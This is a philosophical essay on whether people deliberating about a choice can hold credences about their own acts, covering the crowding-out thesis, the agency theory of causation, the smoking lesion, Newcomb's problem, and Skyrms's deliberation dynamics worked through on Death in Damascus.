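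Marple's case has most of the features that Hájek found objectionable. Her credence is suspended and then returns, and neither change is a case of conditionalization, though she is trying to conditionalize. If she expected at breakfast to spend the afternoon thinking, then on a literal reading of the reflection principle she would have had no credence at breakfast either. The gap also spreads to her credence that the butler will kill again, because she thinks he probably will if he is guilty. The constable can have a firm opinion while she has none, because she knows more than he does. The discovery about identity has a parallel too. If Marple suddenly realises that the butler is a man she once saw trying on a bowler hat, her credence that *that* man is the murderer, which was close to zero, is also suspended.

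The comparison answers the complaint that credences can never have gaps, but it is less successful in explaining why deliberation should produce one. Marple has new evidence to absorb, whereas the diner has only opened the wine list. Liu and Price accept this difference and explain it by appealing to transparency, the idea that someone who is choosing answers "what will I do?" by considering what to do. The bowler hat example has a similar weakness. Marple learns a new fact about the man in the shop, while Hájek's agent may already have used every fact about the person she turns out to be. Liu and Price answer that the agent gains a new way of finding out what that person will do, which is to decide it. This answer also relies on transparency and not on the time that thinking takes.

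It is also likely that Marple still has some credence. If the butler offered her tea, she would presumably refuse it, and she would lock her door that night if she hadn't finished thinking. Her opinion is unsettled, but it still guides what she does. Liu and Price allow that one could describe her as keeping the 75%, marked as under review, and they think the choice between this description and saying she has no credence depends partly on what "credence" means. They also compare her situation to a tennis match in which a computer is reviewing a line call. During the review, the umpire can still be 90% sure that the ball was in. A person can have a credence about what a verdict will be before it is reached, which is how Hájek describes the diner.

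Gaps like Marple's would disappear if she could think instantly, so they depend on how a thinker works. Liu and Price describe two imaginary machines that choose at random between left and right. One tosses an internal coin and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that, and it can't estimate anything until the processor is plugged back in. If choosing takes up all of a person's attention, human beings are like the second machine and lack act credences at the moment of choice. That would be a fact about human psychology, so someone who managed to choose her wine and estimate her choice at the same time would be unusual but not irrational.

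## Knowing what one will do by deciding it

Liu and Price also argue for the crowding-out thesis from the way people answer questions about their own minds. This argument doesn't depend on how much a person can attend to at once.

### Looking through the question

Suppose someone asks the diner whether she believes there will be a third world war. As the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out, she would answer by thinking about the state of the world, not about herself. She treats "do I believe this?" as the question "is this true?" Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to what the belief is about. She can't do this with other people's beliefs or with her own past ones. To find out whether she expected a war last year, she has to consult her memory or her diary.

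Liu and Price take their account of transparency from Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Moran distinguishes two ways of finding out what one believes. The theoretical way is to gather evidence about one's state of mind, as a psychologist would. The deliberative way is to make up one's mind about the matter. He thinks action works similarly. A person who is free to act normally answers "what am I going to do now?" by considering what would be good or feasible, and she knows the answer because she has decided it. Liu and Price conclude that the deliberative way crowds out the theoretical one while she is deliberating, and they think this is the part of the crowding-out thesis that is right.

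In one example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest on his first morning whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. If he says yes to the first question, he has ordered toast and she can put it on his bill, but a yes to the second is only a forecast, and she can't charge him if he changes his mind. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order it today. The extra question is odd, and the reason could be practical. He may be unable to think about both questions at once, his decision may make the forecast pointless, or his expectations may keep shifting while he decides. On Moran's account the reason is more fundamental, because for someone who is deciding, the extra question only repeats the original one.

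But the guest could reply, "I haven't decided, but I usually end up having it." That would help the owner if she were wondering whether to send out for more bread. He has predicted his order from his past choices without placing it, and he can go on deciding afterwards. So the extra question isn't always a repetition. Moran himself allows that a person may have a purely predictive basis for knowing what he will do, though he thinks this isn't the normal situation of free action.

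### What the diner knows that her friend doesn't

Hájek's challenge was that the diner has all the evidence her friend has, and also feels her own slight pull towards red. Price has argued that a deliberating agent has a special authority about her own acts, which "trumps" any prediction of them and leaves that prediction unjustified. Hájek replies that if the diner has this authority, the onlookers should go without credences rather than her, because they lack it.

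Liu and Price answer that the diner can find out what she will drink by deciding it, which her friend can't do. But while she is deciding, she can't also use her past orders as evidence about tonight.

The advantage is real, and it explains why the diner will usually be the first to know what she will choose. The claim that it also prevents her from predicting her choice in the meantime is harder to accept. Someone who will get the result of a medical test in an hour can still rely on the doctor's estimate until then, so the prospect of a better source of knowledge doesn't normally rule out using a worse one. Liu and Price also allow an agent to have credences that come from tentative deliberation. So if the diner feels drawn to red because she has begun to compare the wines, she may base a credence on that even by their account. And Hájek doubts that a lack of evidence would leave her without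 a credence. Someone in a maze who is starting to think about whether to go left or right might reasonably give each a probability of 1/2.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Elizabeth Anscombe drew a related contrast in *Intention* (1957). "I am going to be sick" is normally an estimate of the future, while "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention. As Marušić and Schwenkler explain in *Agency and Evidence*, she thought that reasons for an estimate concern what is likely, while reasons for an intention concern what it would be good to bring about.

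In Anscombe's best-known example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The diner's intention to have red is like the list, and her friend's forecast is like the record.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. The diner doesn't have to hear her own voice to know that she is ordering wine. But Marušić and Schwenkler point out that Anscombe's explicit claim covers only what an agent is already doing. It doesn't show that the diner knows what she will order before she decides.

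In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), David Velleman in effect treats the list as a kind of record. Holton explains in his lecture notes *Free Will XV* that Velleman takes an intention to be a self-fulfilling belief, the belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. If the diner comes to believe in this way that she will have red, she will have it, and likewise for white. The two beliefs contradict each other, but whichever she adopts will be true. Velleman thinks this gives her a freedom she lacks with her other beliefs, since she can adopt either of these two without risk of error. It could also explain why people would feel free even if they weren't.

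Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, builds on both Anscombe and Velleman. On his account, the diner sees her order as up to her when she thinks that deciding on red would cause her to have red. Any evidence about what she will drink must therefore be evidence about what she will decide. But her beliefs about her decision are self-fulfilling, so the more confident she becomes that she will decide on red, the more evidence she has that she will. Joyce concludes that she may disregard her record of ordering red. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis and limits it to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and thinks depend only on her decision.

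Joyce says this would be wishful thinking if the diner's beliefs didn't make themselves true. In his model, her confidence that she will decide on red rises as red comes to look better than white, and she has decided once she is certain. Her beliefs about her decision are among the causes of what she does, although they don't justify it. He therefore holds that deliberation doesn't crowd out prediction but "mandates it".

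Liu and Price raise a difficulty by imagining a coin with "The result is heads" printed on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever statement lands face up is true, but anyone could have had evidence beforehand about how the coin would fall. Similarly, the diner's record is evidence about which self-fulfilling belief she will end up with. Joyce's argument shows that she would make no factual mistake by deciding on white, however often she has had red, but not that she may ignore her record before deciding. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* also criticizes accounts on which evidence doesn't constrain an agent's beliefs about her own acts, and presents accounts based on ignorance, like Levi's, as more promising.

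### Whether Joyce and Levi agree

Although Joyce says that deliberation mandates prediction, Liu and Price think that he and Levi disagree only about whether to call an unfinished intention a belief. Ramsey wrote that an agent's own present act is not "an intellectual problem" for her, because she can make it true or false. Joyce likewise thinks that she doesn't work out what she will do from prior evidence. Liu and Price find his principle slightly too weak. He says that the diner *need not* follow her evidence, as if she still could, but they think she set that kind of inquiry aside when she started to deliberate.

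They also use transparency to explain why it is a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", which Joyce asserts without explanation. This isn't obviously a fallacy, since a person might want to confirm her own prediction. They argue that during deliberation her credence about the act comes from her reasons for doing it, so it can't be one of those reasons. But her memory of an earlier prediction can be a reason. For example, the diner could have red because she told her friend she would and wants to be proved right.

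Their case for agreement is convincing about how intentions arise, but less so about what follows. In the case of the chef who guessed the diner's order, causal decision theory needs the diner to have a credence about what she will order before it can recommend a wine. The theory can advise her if her leaning towards red is a credence of 0.7, as Joyce would count it, but not if it is an unfinished intention with no probability, as Levi would. How her leaning is classified affects what she can infer from it, so the disagreement between Joyce and Levi isn't only about words.

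Liu and Price could answer that their version of the thesis lets her keep the 0.7 because it came from tentative deliberation. They exclude only credences she forms from ordinary evidence while deliberating. This answer brings them close to Joyce, but it gives up the strong thesis, on which she has no credences about her options from any source. Levi's arguments from betting rates and vacuity also apply to credences that come from deliberation.

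### Agents and objects

Hájek also discusses an argument that Jennie Louise set out in 2009:

1. To deliberate about what to do, a person has to presuppose that she is an agent, who can act for reasons.
2. To predict what she will do, she has to presuppose that she is merely "an object in the world", subject to causes outside her control.
3. So if she uses self-prediction in deliberating, she assumes both that she is an agent and that she isn't.

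Louise compares the result to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it is raining, but I don't believe it". She doesn't explicitly endorse the argument, but she thinks it poses a real problem if agency is all or nothing. She avoids the problem by saying that agency comes in degrees.

Hájek rejects the second premise. The diner's friend may predict that she will have red by imagining being in her place and thinking about what she enjoys, which treats her as someone who acts for reasons. The diner can predict her choice next week in the same way, and Hájek sees no reason why she couldn't predict tonight's. Some of his opponents say that she can't take both points of view at once, just as nobody can see the duck-rabbit drawing as both a duck and a rabbit at once. He answers that a person can have a credence without attending to it. He adds that committees deliberate and may have credences too,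 though they have no experiences.

Vavova argues in *Deliberation and prediction* that Hájek has refuted bad versions of the thesis and missed the best one. She thinks his examples are too easy, since a diner who has decided on red wine has nothing difficult left to do. She considers a woman thinking of running a marathon who has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. The woman would be irrational to believe that she will keep a resolution to run it, but it is hard to see how she can sincerely make one if she thinks she probably won't keep it. A woman starting out in philosophy may face the same problem if she knows how many women leave the field.

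Vavova compares the runner with someone who always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race, because the organisers draw lots. A bookie would offer the same odds on both. Vavova argues that a runner who viewed the two figures in the same way would be treating something that is up to her as if it weren't, which might cause her to fail. She agrees with Hájek that the bookie isn't doing anything objectionable. The bookie ignores the runner's agency, but this does no harm because the bookie isn't deciding whether to run.

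Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction. The runner can have the 30% credence, and she needs it, because someone who ignores how hard a task is will prepare badly for it. Vavova sketches two ways the odds might count differently for the runner. She may have a lower credence in failing than the objective chance would suggest, which breaks the Principal Principle, or she may regard her record as weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery. Either way, the runner has an act credence. So Vavova is right that Hájek overlooks difficult acts, but her alternative concedes his main point, and she says herself that it isn't the thesis he attacks.

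### Which 80% is up to the runner

Marušić and Schwenkler describe a runner with better prospects. She has an 80% chance of getting a starting place by lottery and, if she gets one and nothing outside her control prevents her, an 80% chance of running. Ignoring such obstacles, an onlooker should multiply the two and put her chance of running at 64%.

Marušić and Schwenkler think that she must handle the two uncertainties differently. The draw isn't up to her, so she can decide to run *if she gets a place*. But she can't make her decision conditional on running, or on still wanting to run when the day comes. An injured ankle would give her a reason to stay at home, but a wish to sleep in would only give her a reason to pull herself together. So only the 80% for running is up to her, and she shouldn't treat it as a forecast. If she did, she would have to say "I will run, though there is a 20%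 chance that I won't", which they consider incoherent. On their view, she settles whether she will run by her reasoning, so her belief that she will run doesn't need evidence. This is their answer to Rae Langton, who objected that on a view like Velleman's, forming an intention takes an unjustified leap of faith.

They don't claim that the runner knows she will run. The 20% chance of failure prevents her from knowing this, just as someone who does a long calculation by hand and gets it right doesn't know that the answer is right if she has evidence that she often makes slips. But if the 20% chance can prevent knowledge, it also seems to count against the truth of "I will run" from her point of view, which is usually expressed as a credence below 1.

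She also needs the figure for planning. Marušić and Schwenkler want her to prepare for her own weakness, for example by watching films about runners in the week before the race. How much to prepare depends on how likely she is to weaken. Suppose she has a 50% chance of running if she trains alone, 80% if she joins a group and 82% if she also hires a trainer. To see that the group is worth paying for and the trainer probably isn't, she has to treat these figures as forecasts of what she will do. More generally, *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that refusing to predict one's own choices goes too far, because people who know that they procrastinate or lose their tempers have a responsibility to manage themselves.

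The race is also months away, and Levi allows credences about later choices. He could let the runner have a credence of 0.8 about what she will do on the day, and deny her only a credence about whether she will now resolve to run. Marušić and Schwenkler's view is stricter in this respect.

The 80% for running is up to the runner in the sense that she can raise it by training and by being resolute, but it still belongs in a forecast. If her sister asks whether to buy a non-refundable ticket to come and watch, "I'll run if I get a place" is a sincere report of what the runner has decided. But suggesting that the lottery is the only risk would mislead her sister, who needs the 64% figure.

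## Agents' probabilities and the agency theory of causation

In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript, Ramsey suggested that the difference between cause and effect comes from the situation of someone who is deliberating. He thought that whatever a person might now choose is, for her, irrelevant to everything in the past. Other people, and she herself later, can treat her choice as a sign of what happened before it. But while she is choosing, her choice affects only the probabilities of future events. He concluded that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency".

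Liu and Price quote a footnote in which Ramsey restricts this to the present. A person can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" about a later act, but only by treating her future self as separate from her present self. Ramsey was analysing how people come to make causal judgements, and *Epilogue*, a chapter on his pragmatism, stresses that he didn't offer this analysis as a theory of what causation is. Price and Peter Menzies built such a theory on Ramsey's analysis in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993).

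### The smoker and the lesion

Suppose one person in five has a brain lesion that makes people inclined to smoke, and 90% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Among 1,000 people there are then 340 smokers, of whom 180 have the lesion, and 660 non-smokers, of whom 20 have it. An observer who sees a stranger smoke should therefore give the lesion a probability of 180/340, or 0.53. If the stranger doesn't smoke, the probability is 20/660, or 0.03.

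Consider a woman who is deciding whether to smoke and knows nothing else that bears on whether she has the lesion. Price holds that she should assign the lesion a probability of 0.2 whether or not she smokes. He calls this an agent probability, the probability an agent assigns to an event given an act that she treats as her own free choice, with no prior causes. The lesion explains why other people smoke, but because she treats her own choice as uncaused, she should not take her smoking as evidence that she has the lesion.

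According to the agency theory, A causes B if doing A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. In terms of probabilities, A causes B if A raises the agent probability of B. Suppose that half of the people with the lesion get a certain cancer and a tenth of those without it do, whether or not they smoke. Suppose also that 70% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have stained fingers, with or without the lesion.

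| | **Observer, if she smokes** | **Observer, if she doesn't** | **Agent, if she smokes** | **Agent, if she doesn't** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lesion** | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Cancer** | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| **Stained fingers** | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

To the observer, smoking is evidence of all three. For the agent, it changes only the probability of stained fingers, so in this story smoking causes stained fingers and doesn't cause the cancer. The theory also gives the right direction of causation between smoking and the lesion. A surgeon who could create the lesion would assign a probability of 0.9 to her patient's smoking if she created it and 0.2 if she didn't, so the lesion causes smoking.

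The computer scientist Judea Pearl gets the same figures by a different method. He draws causal relations as arrows, here from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, and from smoking to stained fingers. An intervention sets smoking to a chosen value and deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking. The lesion keeps its probability of 0.2 because it is no longer connected to whether the woman smokes. In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, Ortega (2015) argues that an agent that learns has to separate its actions from its observations, since the two require different changes of belief. An agent that treated its own smoking as an observation would wrongly infer that it probably had the lesion.

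Pearl's method requires the arrows to work out what an intervention does. Menzies and Price want to use agent probabilities to explain what the arrows mean, so they need some other reason for the woman to disregard the link between the lesion and her choice.

### Price's argument that the agent has no evidence

Price has tried to supply such a reason. Hájek quotes him distancing himself from a view he attributes to Pearl, that there is evidence about how people will choose but they should ignore it when the choice is theirs. Price thinks that from the chooser's own point of view no such evidence exists. Hájek turns this into an argument for the crowding-out thesis:

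1. While you are deliberating, you have no evidence about how you will choose.
2. Your credences should reflect your evidence.
3. So you should have no credence about how you will choose.

Hájek rejects the first premise for the reasons he gave about the diner. The woman has evidence from her past behaviour, and perhaps from a slight inclination to smoke that only she can feel. Against the second premise, he says that credences should also reflect prior probabilities, which a person has before getting any evidence. She could have had a prior probability for smoking long before the question arose.

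He also doubts that the conclusion follows, because perhaps someone with no evidence should treat the alternatives as equally probable, as in his example of the maze. This principle has well-known counterexamples, but people still rely on it in particular cases. In the Monty Hall puzzle, where a prize is behind one of three doors, people start by giving each door a probability of 1/3.

Hájek does not find the argument in Ramsey either. If an agent's choice is irrelevant to the past, then the past is irrelevant to her choice, because probabilistic independence is symmetrical. But she could still have other evidence about what she will choose, and Hájek thinks Ramsey would have been happy with credences that rest on no evidence at all.

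Hájek's objections to the crowding-out thesis seem right, but they do less damage to the agency theory. Suppose the woman is 70% sure that she will smoke. She can still give the lesion a probability of 0.2 both if she smokes and if she doesn't, and she could do the same if she were 10% sure. The theory requires her choice to be independent of the lesion, which is compatible with any credence that she will smoke. She only has to refuse to apply the population's figures of 0.9 and 0.2 to her present choice.

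The inclination that Hájek mentions can even help Price. Suppose that the lesion affects smoking only by producing a craving, which 90% of people with the lesion have and 20% of people without it. If the woman feels the craving, her probability of having the lesion should rise from 0.2 to 0.53 before she decides anything. It should then stay at 0.53 whether or not she smokes, because smoking is no further evidence of the lesion once she knows about the craving. Since the probability is the same for both options, smoking still doesn't come out as a cause of the lesion.

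Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and Eells's view of Newcomb's problem is related to it. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, uses it to argue that a smoker who counts abstaining as good news about her lesion has made a mistake about probabilities. David Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents who know their own minds, but he wanted decision theory to advise other people too. Price answers that someone who knows the causes doesn't need introspection. If causal beliefs are beliefs about what an agent should count as evidence, then a woman who knows that smoking doesn't cause the lesion already knows that her choice isn't evidence of it.

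### Circularity, human agents and earthquakes

That answer shows why critics call the theory circular. The theory explains causing as a way of bringing something about, which sounds like the same thing, and it defines agent probabilities by an act that has no prior causes. Menzies and Price reply by comparing causation with colour, traditionally called a secondary quality. Someone might say that to be red is to look red to normal people in good light. This isn't circular if a child can learn what "looks red" means from examples, without first having "red" defined. Similarly, people experience doing one thing and thereby achieving another from an early age, and they can learn from this what bringing something about is.

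The comparison works better for "bringing about" than for "no prior causes". Price could replace the second phrase with "nothing earlier is evidence for the act". But the smoker then needs a reason to apply the statistics to everyone except herself, and the natural reason, that the lesion produces smoking and smoking doesn't produce the lesion, is causal. If her reason is instead that she is the one deciding, she relies either on Price's argument about evidence or on the view that deciding is a special way of knowing what one will do. So the theory depends more on the debate about deliberation than the arithmetic suggests.

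A different worry is that the theory makes causation depend on us. James Woodward also explains causes by what would happen under interventions, but he defines an intervention without mentioning agents, and he finds the view of Menzies and Price implausibly subjective. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that the two accounts are closer than Woodward believes, though he concedes that the 1993 account lacks some elements that Woodward rightly stresses. Price also holds that there were causes before there were agents. He argues that ripe tomatoes would be red in a world where nobody could see them, because they would still look red to a normal observer if there were one. Similarly, a volcano caused ash clouds long before anyone could have used it to make them.

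Price does think that causation depends in another way on a point of view. Price (2005), in *Causal Perspectivalism*, argues that creatures in different circumstances could have our causal concepts and apply them differently. He imagines a region where the physical processes that give time its apparent direction run the other way. Agents there would deliberate about what we call the past, and would describe what we call effects as causes. DeWitt objects that Price's argument rests on an unacceptable premise. In DeWitt's alternative account, human concerns and practices help people identify causes, but the causal relation itself doesn't depend on anyone's perspective.

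The agency theory must also account for causes that nobody could bring about. Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, and no agent can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price reply that intrinsic features of a situation enable someone to use one event to produce another, and that other situations may have similar features on a scale that nobody can control. Seismologists can make blocks slip in a laboratory, and the plates resemble those blocks in the relevant respects.

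But it is hard to specify the relevant respects without saying that they are the ones that make the blocks slip. Price's later definition avoids this by asking what an expert agent would believe if she were deciding whether to bring the event about, so it doesn't matter that no actual agent can. This seems the better reply, but the difficulty then becomes how the expert knows. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues more broadly that the link between agency and causation can't account for all the conditions under which we use causal language.

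### Evidence from the future

Price's later definition comes from his work on Newcomb's problem and crystal balls. Suppose someone is offered a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if she bets on heads and wins, and $50 if she bets on tails and wins. A seer she has good reason to trust tells her that the coin is fair but lands tails 99% of the time when she bets. Betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25 if she goes by the chances, but $1 and $49.50 if she goes by the seer's 99% figure.

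Lewis's Principal Principle tells people to match their credences to the chances, but he made an exception for information of this kind. So he should advise her to bet on tails. Price then adds the option of not betting, and says the coin behaves normally if she doesn't bet. The seer has now told her only how probable tails is *if she bets*. Lewis's causal decision theory uses credences that aren't conditional on acts, and Price says the only such credence available for heads is the chance, 0.5. The theory then recommends heads. It seems absurd that adding an option to refuse free money should change which bet is better.

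Price's claim about the available credence holds only if she has no credence that she will bet. If that credence is *x*, her overall credence in heads is 0.01*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), or 0.5 − 0.49*x*. Tails is the better bet when this is below one third, so when *x* is above about 0.34. Since the bet is free, she should be nearly certain that she will take it, and causal decision theory then recommends tails. The difficulty for Lewis therefore depends on the strong thesis.

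Another of Price's cases doesn't depend on it. A closed box will contain $1 million if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and an open box contains $1,000. The seer reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the closed box and heads for 99% of people who take both. Taking both pays $1,000 more however the coin lands, so causal decision theory won't recommend taking only the closed box, whatever the agent's act credences. On the seer's figures, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both.

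Price's solution adapts a proposal by the philosopher Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on what to believe given all the evidence. For Hall, a reliable seer never conflicts with the chances, because her information shows that the chances are not what they seemed. Price treats causation the same way. On his definition, B is causally dependent on A if an expert agent, deciding whether to bring about A, would give B a different probability given A. Taking one box therefore helps to cause tails. In the original Newcomb's problem, it helps to cause the prediction the predictor has already made.

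Causal and evidential decision theory then both recommend one box. Joyce objects that someone who takes one box and wins the million must admit that she would have won $1,000 more by taking both. Price denies this, since on his account the million depended on her choice. He also allows people to keep a narrower notion of cause, but says that the rational choice in these strange cases would still follow the evidence. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that the mere possibility of causal facts like these creates a dilemma for those who take both boxes.

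This solution gives up Ramsey's starting point, because a choice that is evidence for an earlier prediction isn't irrelevant to the past. It also has an odd consequence for the smoker. Suppose that the lesion leads people to smoke without giving them a craving, and that the figures of 0.9 and 0.2 hold even among people who deliberate exactly as she does and know everything she knows. If her choice is then evidence about the lesion, Price's definition implies either that she isn't really choosing or that her choice affects whether she already has the lesion. Few people would find the second implication easier to accept than the view that a choice can be evidence of something it doesn't affect.

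### A machine with a causal point of view

The charge that the theory depends on human beings would be weaker if something much simpler could have the agent's point of view. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a minimal machine of this kind. It has sensors, actuators that act on its surroundings, a memory that records what the sensors detect and what the actuators do, and a component that learns how the two are related. It also needs a steady supply of usable energy, because a machine in equilibrium with its surroundings could not measure or control anything.

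In Milburn and Shrapnel's simplest example, the machine fires particles towards a small hill. Slow particles roll back and fast ones go over the top. At first it fires both kinds equally often, but it gets a reward whenever a particle returns, so it learns to fire slow ones. Someone who can't see its records would describe only a device exchanging heat and work with its environment. Milburn and Shrapnel hold that causal relations appear only in the relation between what the machine did and what it sensed. The direction from cause to effect comes from a physical difference between the machine's actuators, which do work on the world, and its sensors, which the world does work on.

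A machine couldn't learn what causes what from sensors alone. A rover on Mars would find that its light and temperature readings rise and fall together, but this wouldn't show that either reading causes the other. The machine also needs to act, and in these examples it can choose its early actions at random. Its actions are then independent of everything earlier that might also affect the results, just as the smoker's choice is supposed to be when she treats it as having no prior causes. Scientists randomise experiments to get the same independence.

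This gives agent probabilities a physical basis, but without appealing to deliberation. After Price drew their attention to Ramsey's remark, Milburn and Shrapnel ask whether such a machine could assign a probability to its own actions, and answer that their model is "too simple to ground the concept of agential volition". An outsider would give each of its random actions the same probability, and it would be hard to claim that the machine controls them. A person who smokes because she has thought about it isn't choosing at random, so she needs some other reason to treat her choice as independent of the lesion. Fernandes's *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* keeps deliberation central, and identifies causal relations with the evidential relations that people need when they decide on one thing in order to achieve another.

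## Deliberation as the revision of probabilities for one's acts

In Brian Skyrms's theory of "dynamic deliberation" (1990), deciding largely consists of revising one's act credences, whereas Spohn held that they play no role in deciding. A person begins undecided, with some credence that she will take each of her options. She evaluates the options given those credences and becomes more confident that she will take the ones that look better. Her new credences may change how good the options look, so she evaluates them again. Hájek cites this theory against the crowding-out thesis because it holds that people use act credences to deliberate.

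### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who adapted an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death says he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes the version of the Death in Damascus story that Gibbard and Harper use as a decision problem. Death has an appointment book, written weeks ago from very reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in. If the man in the story expects to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer, but if he expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer.

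In the version that Khan (2023) analyses in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, a woman called Tereza values survival at 10 and death at 0, and going to Aleppo costs her 1. Suppose that the book is right 90% of the time, whichever city she chooses, and let *p* be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Causal decision theory holds this credence fixed while she compares the cities, which gives:

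Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8*p*) − 1 = 8 − 8*p*

Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8*p*) = 1 + 8*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 0.4375. Aleppo looks better below that figure, and Damascus looks better above it. Evidential decision theory avoids this difficulty because it gives Aleppo a value of 0 and Damascus a value of 1 whatever *p* is. On this theory, Tereza should stay in Damascus.

Skyrms's rule compares each option with the value of being undecided, which is the average of the options' values weighted by her act credences. The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), whose maker signs as "wo", uses this formula:

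new *P*(*A*) = (*k* × *P*(*A*) + Cov(*A*)) / (*k* + the sum of Cov over all options)

Cov(*A*), the "covetability" of *A*, is the amount by which *A* is better than being undecided, or zero if it isn't better. The constant *k* measures caution, so a higher *k* means smaller steps.

Suppose that Tereza starts with *p* = 0.2 and that *k* is 10. Aleppo is worth 6.4 and Damascus 2.6, so being undecided is worth 0.2 × 6.4 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 3.36. Aleppo's covetability is 6.4 − 3.36 = 3.04, and that of Damascus is zero. Her new credence in Aleppo is (10 × 0.2 + 3.04) / (10 + 3.04), or about 0.39. She then repeats the calculation with this figure:

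| | **Credence in Aleppo** | **Value of Aleppo** | **Value of Damascus** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.20 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| **After one step** | 0.39 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| **After two steps** | 0.42 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| **At rest** | 0.4375 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Pacuit's lecture slides, *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, give Skyrms's explanation of why she doesn't simply go to Aleppo, even though it is better by 3.8 at the start. If she thinks that further deliberation will give her relevant information, and that there is any chance this will change her decision, it would be incoherent for her to stop deliberating.

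How smoothly she gets to 0.4375 depends on her caution. If *k* is 1, her credence jumps from 0.2 to 0.80, falls to 0.14, and then keeps swinging between about 0.13 and 0.83. Armendt notes that she is certain to reach the resting point in this problem if she revises her credences continuously. If she revises them in steps, she may oscillate, but she will still get there if the steps shrink suitably.

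### What it means to come to rest

At a probability of 0.4375, Tereza finds the cities equally good, so she has no reason to become more confident that she will be in either. But she hasn't decided, and she has to be in one of them tomorrow.

Armendt and Joyce treat this as an ordinary tie, in which she may pick either city. But the tie disappears once she picks. If she becomes certain that she will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 9. If she becomes certain that she will stay, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 8. Either way she will wish she had chosen the other city, and if she starts deliberating again, her probability of going to Aleppo will return to 0.4375. So picking can settle the matter only if it also ends her deliberation.

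Jeffrey's ratifiability is a test for this kind of regret. A choice is ratifiable if the person would still prefer it supposing she had decided on it. Jeffrey introduced the requirement to make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory about cases like Newcomb's problem. Neither city is a ratifiable choice. Harper pointed out that a mixed act, which leaves the choice to chance with fixed probabilities, can be ratifiable. In the original story, where the journey costs nothing, the ratifiable mixture gives each city a probability of 0.5. In Tereza's case, it gives Aleppo a probability of 0.4375. If she learned that she had chosen this mixture, she would think the cities equally good and have no reason to change.

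Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that nobody who decides rationally should expect, when she decides, to regret it later. He calls this requirement "Piaf's maxim", after Edith Piaf's song. He argues that evidential decision theory violates it and that standard causal decision theory doesn't. But he thinks that unstable choices like Tereza's still show a problem with the causal theory, and his "deliberational decision theory" is meant to solve it. On this theory, as Armendt explains, a mixed act doesn't require a coin or a die. Someone who acts while her credence in Aleppo is 0.4375 and her credence in Damascus is 0.5625 thereby performs the mixed act with those probabilities.

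### Whether she has to get there

Arntzenius doesn't think an ideally rational person would go through the steps in the table, because she would never have had the wrong credences in the first place. He therefore requires her to be in equilibrium all along, and treats the step-by-step process as a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists.

Joyce reaches a similar requirement from the rule that a person should take account of all freely available relevant information before she decides. Each step of Tereza's deliberation supplies such information until her probabilities for her acts stop changing, so only then can she evaluate the cities properly. Even at the start, causal decision theory recommends what it will recommend at the end, which is to pick either city. Unlike Arntzenius, Joyce doesn't think that foreseeing regret counts against an act.

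Armendt thinks neither requirement belongs in causal decision theory. On his view, the theory's recommendations are correct at every moment, relative to the agent's beliefs at that moment. If the last camel leaves while Tereza's credence in Aleppo is 0.2, she should be on it. If her credence is 0.7 when it leaves, Aleppo is worth 2.4 and Damascus 6.6, so she should stay. Deliberation takes time, and Joyce would agree that it can be rational to act early when the disadvantages of thinking longer are too great. Armendt points out that the exact resting point is hard to calculate when the outcomes and the reliability of the predictions are uneven. He recommends a rule of thumb, "just pick", for people who can see where their deliberation is heading.

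Armendt seems right that a theory of choice should give advice to a person who has run out of time. But such a theory may advise two people to go to different cities only because one thought for a minute longer. Joyce and Arntzenius avoid this by giving both people the same advice, but only someone with unlimited time is sure to be able to follow it.

### The Psychopath Button

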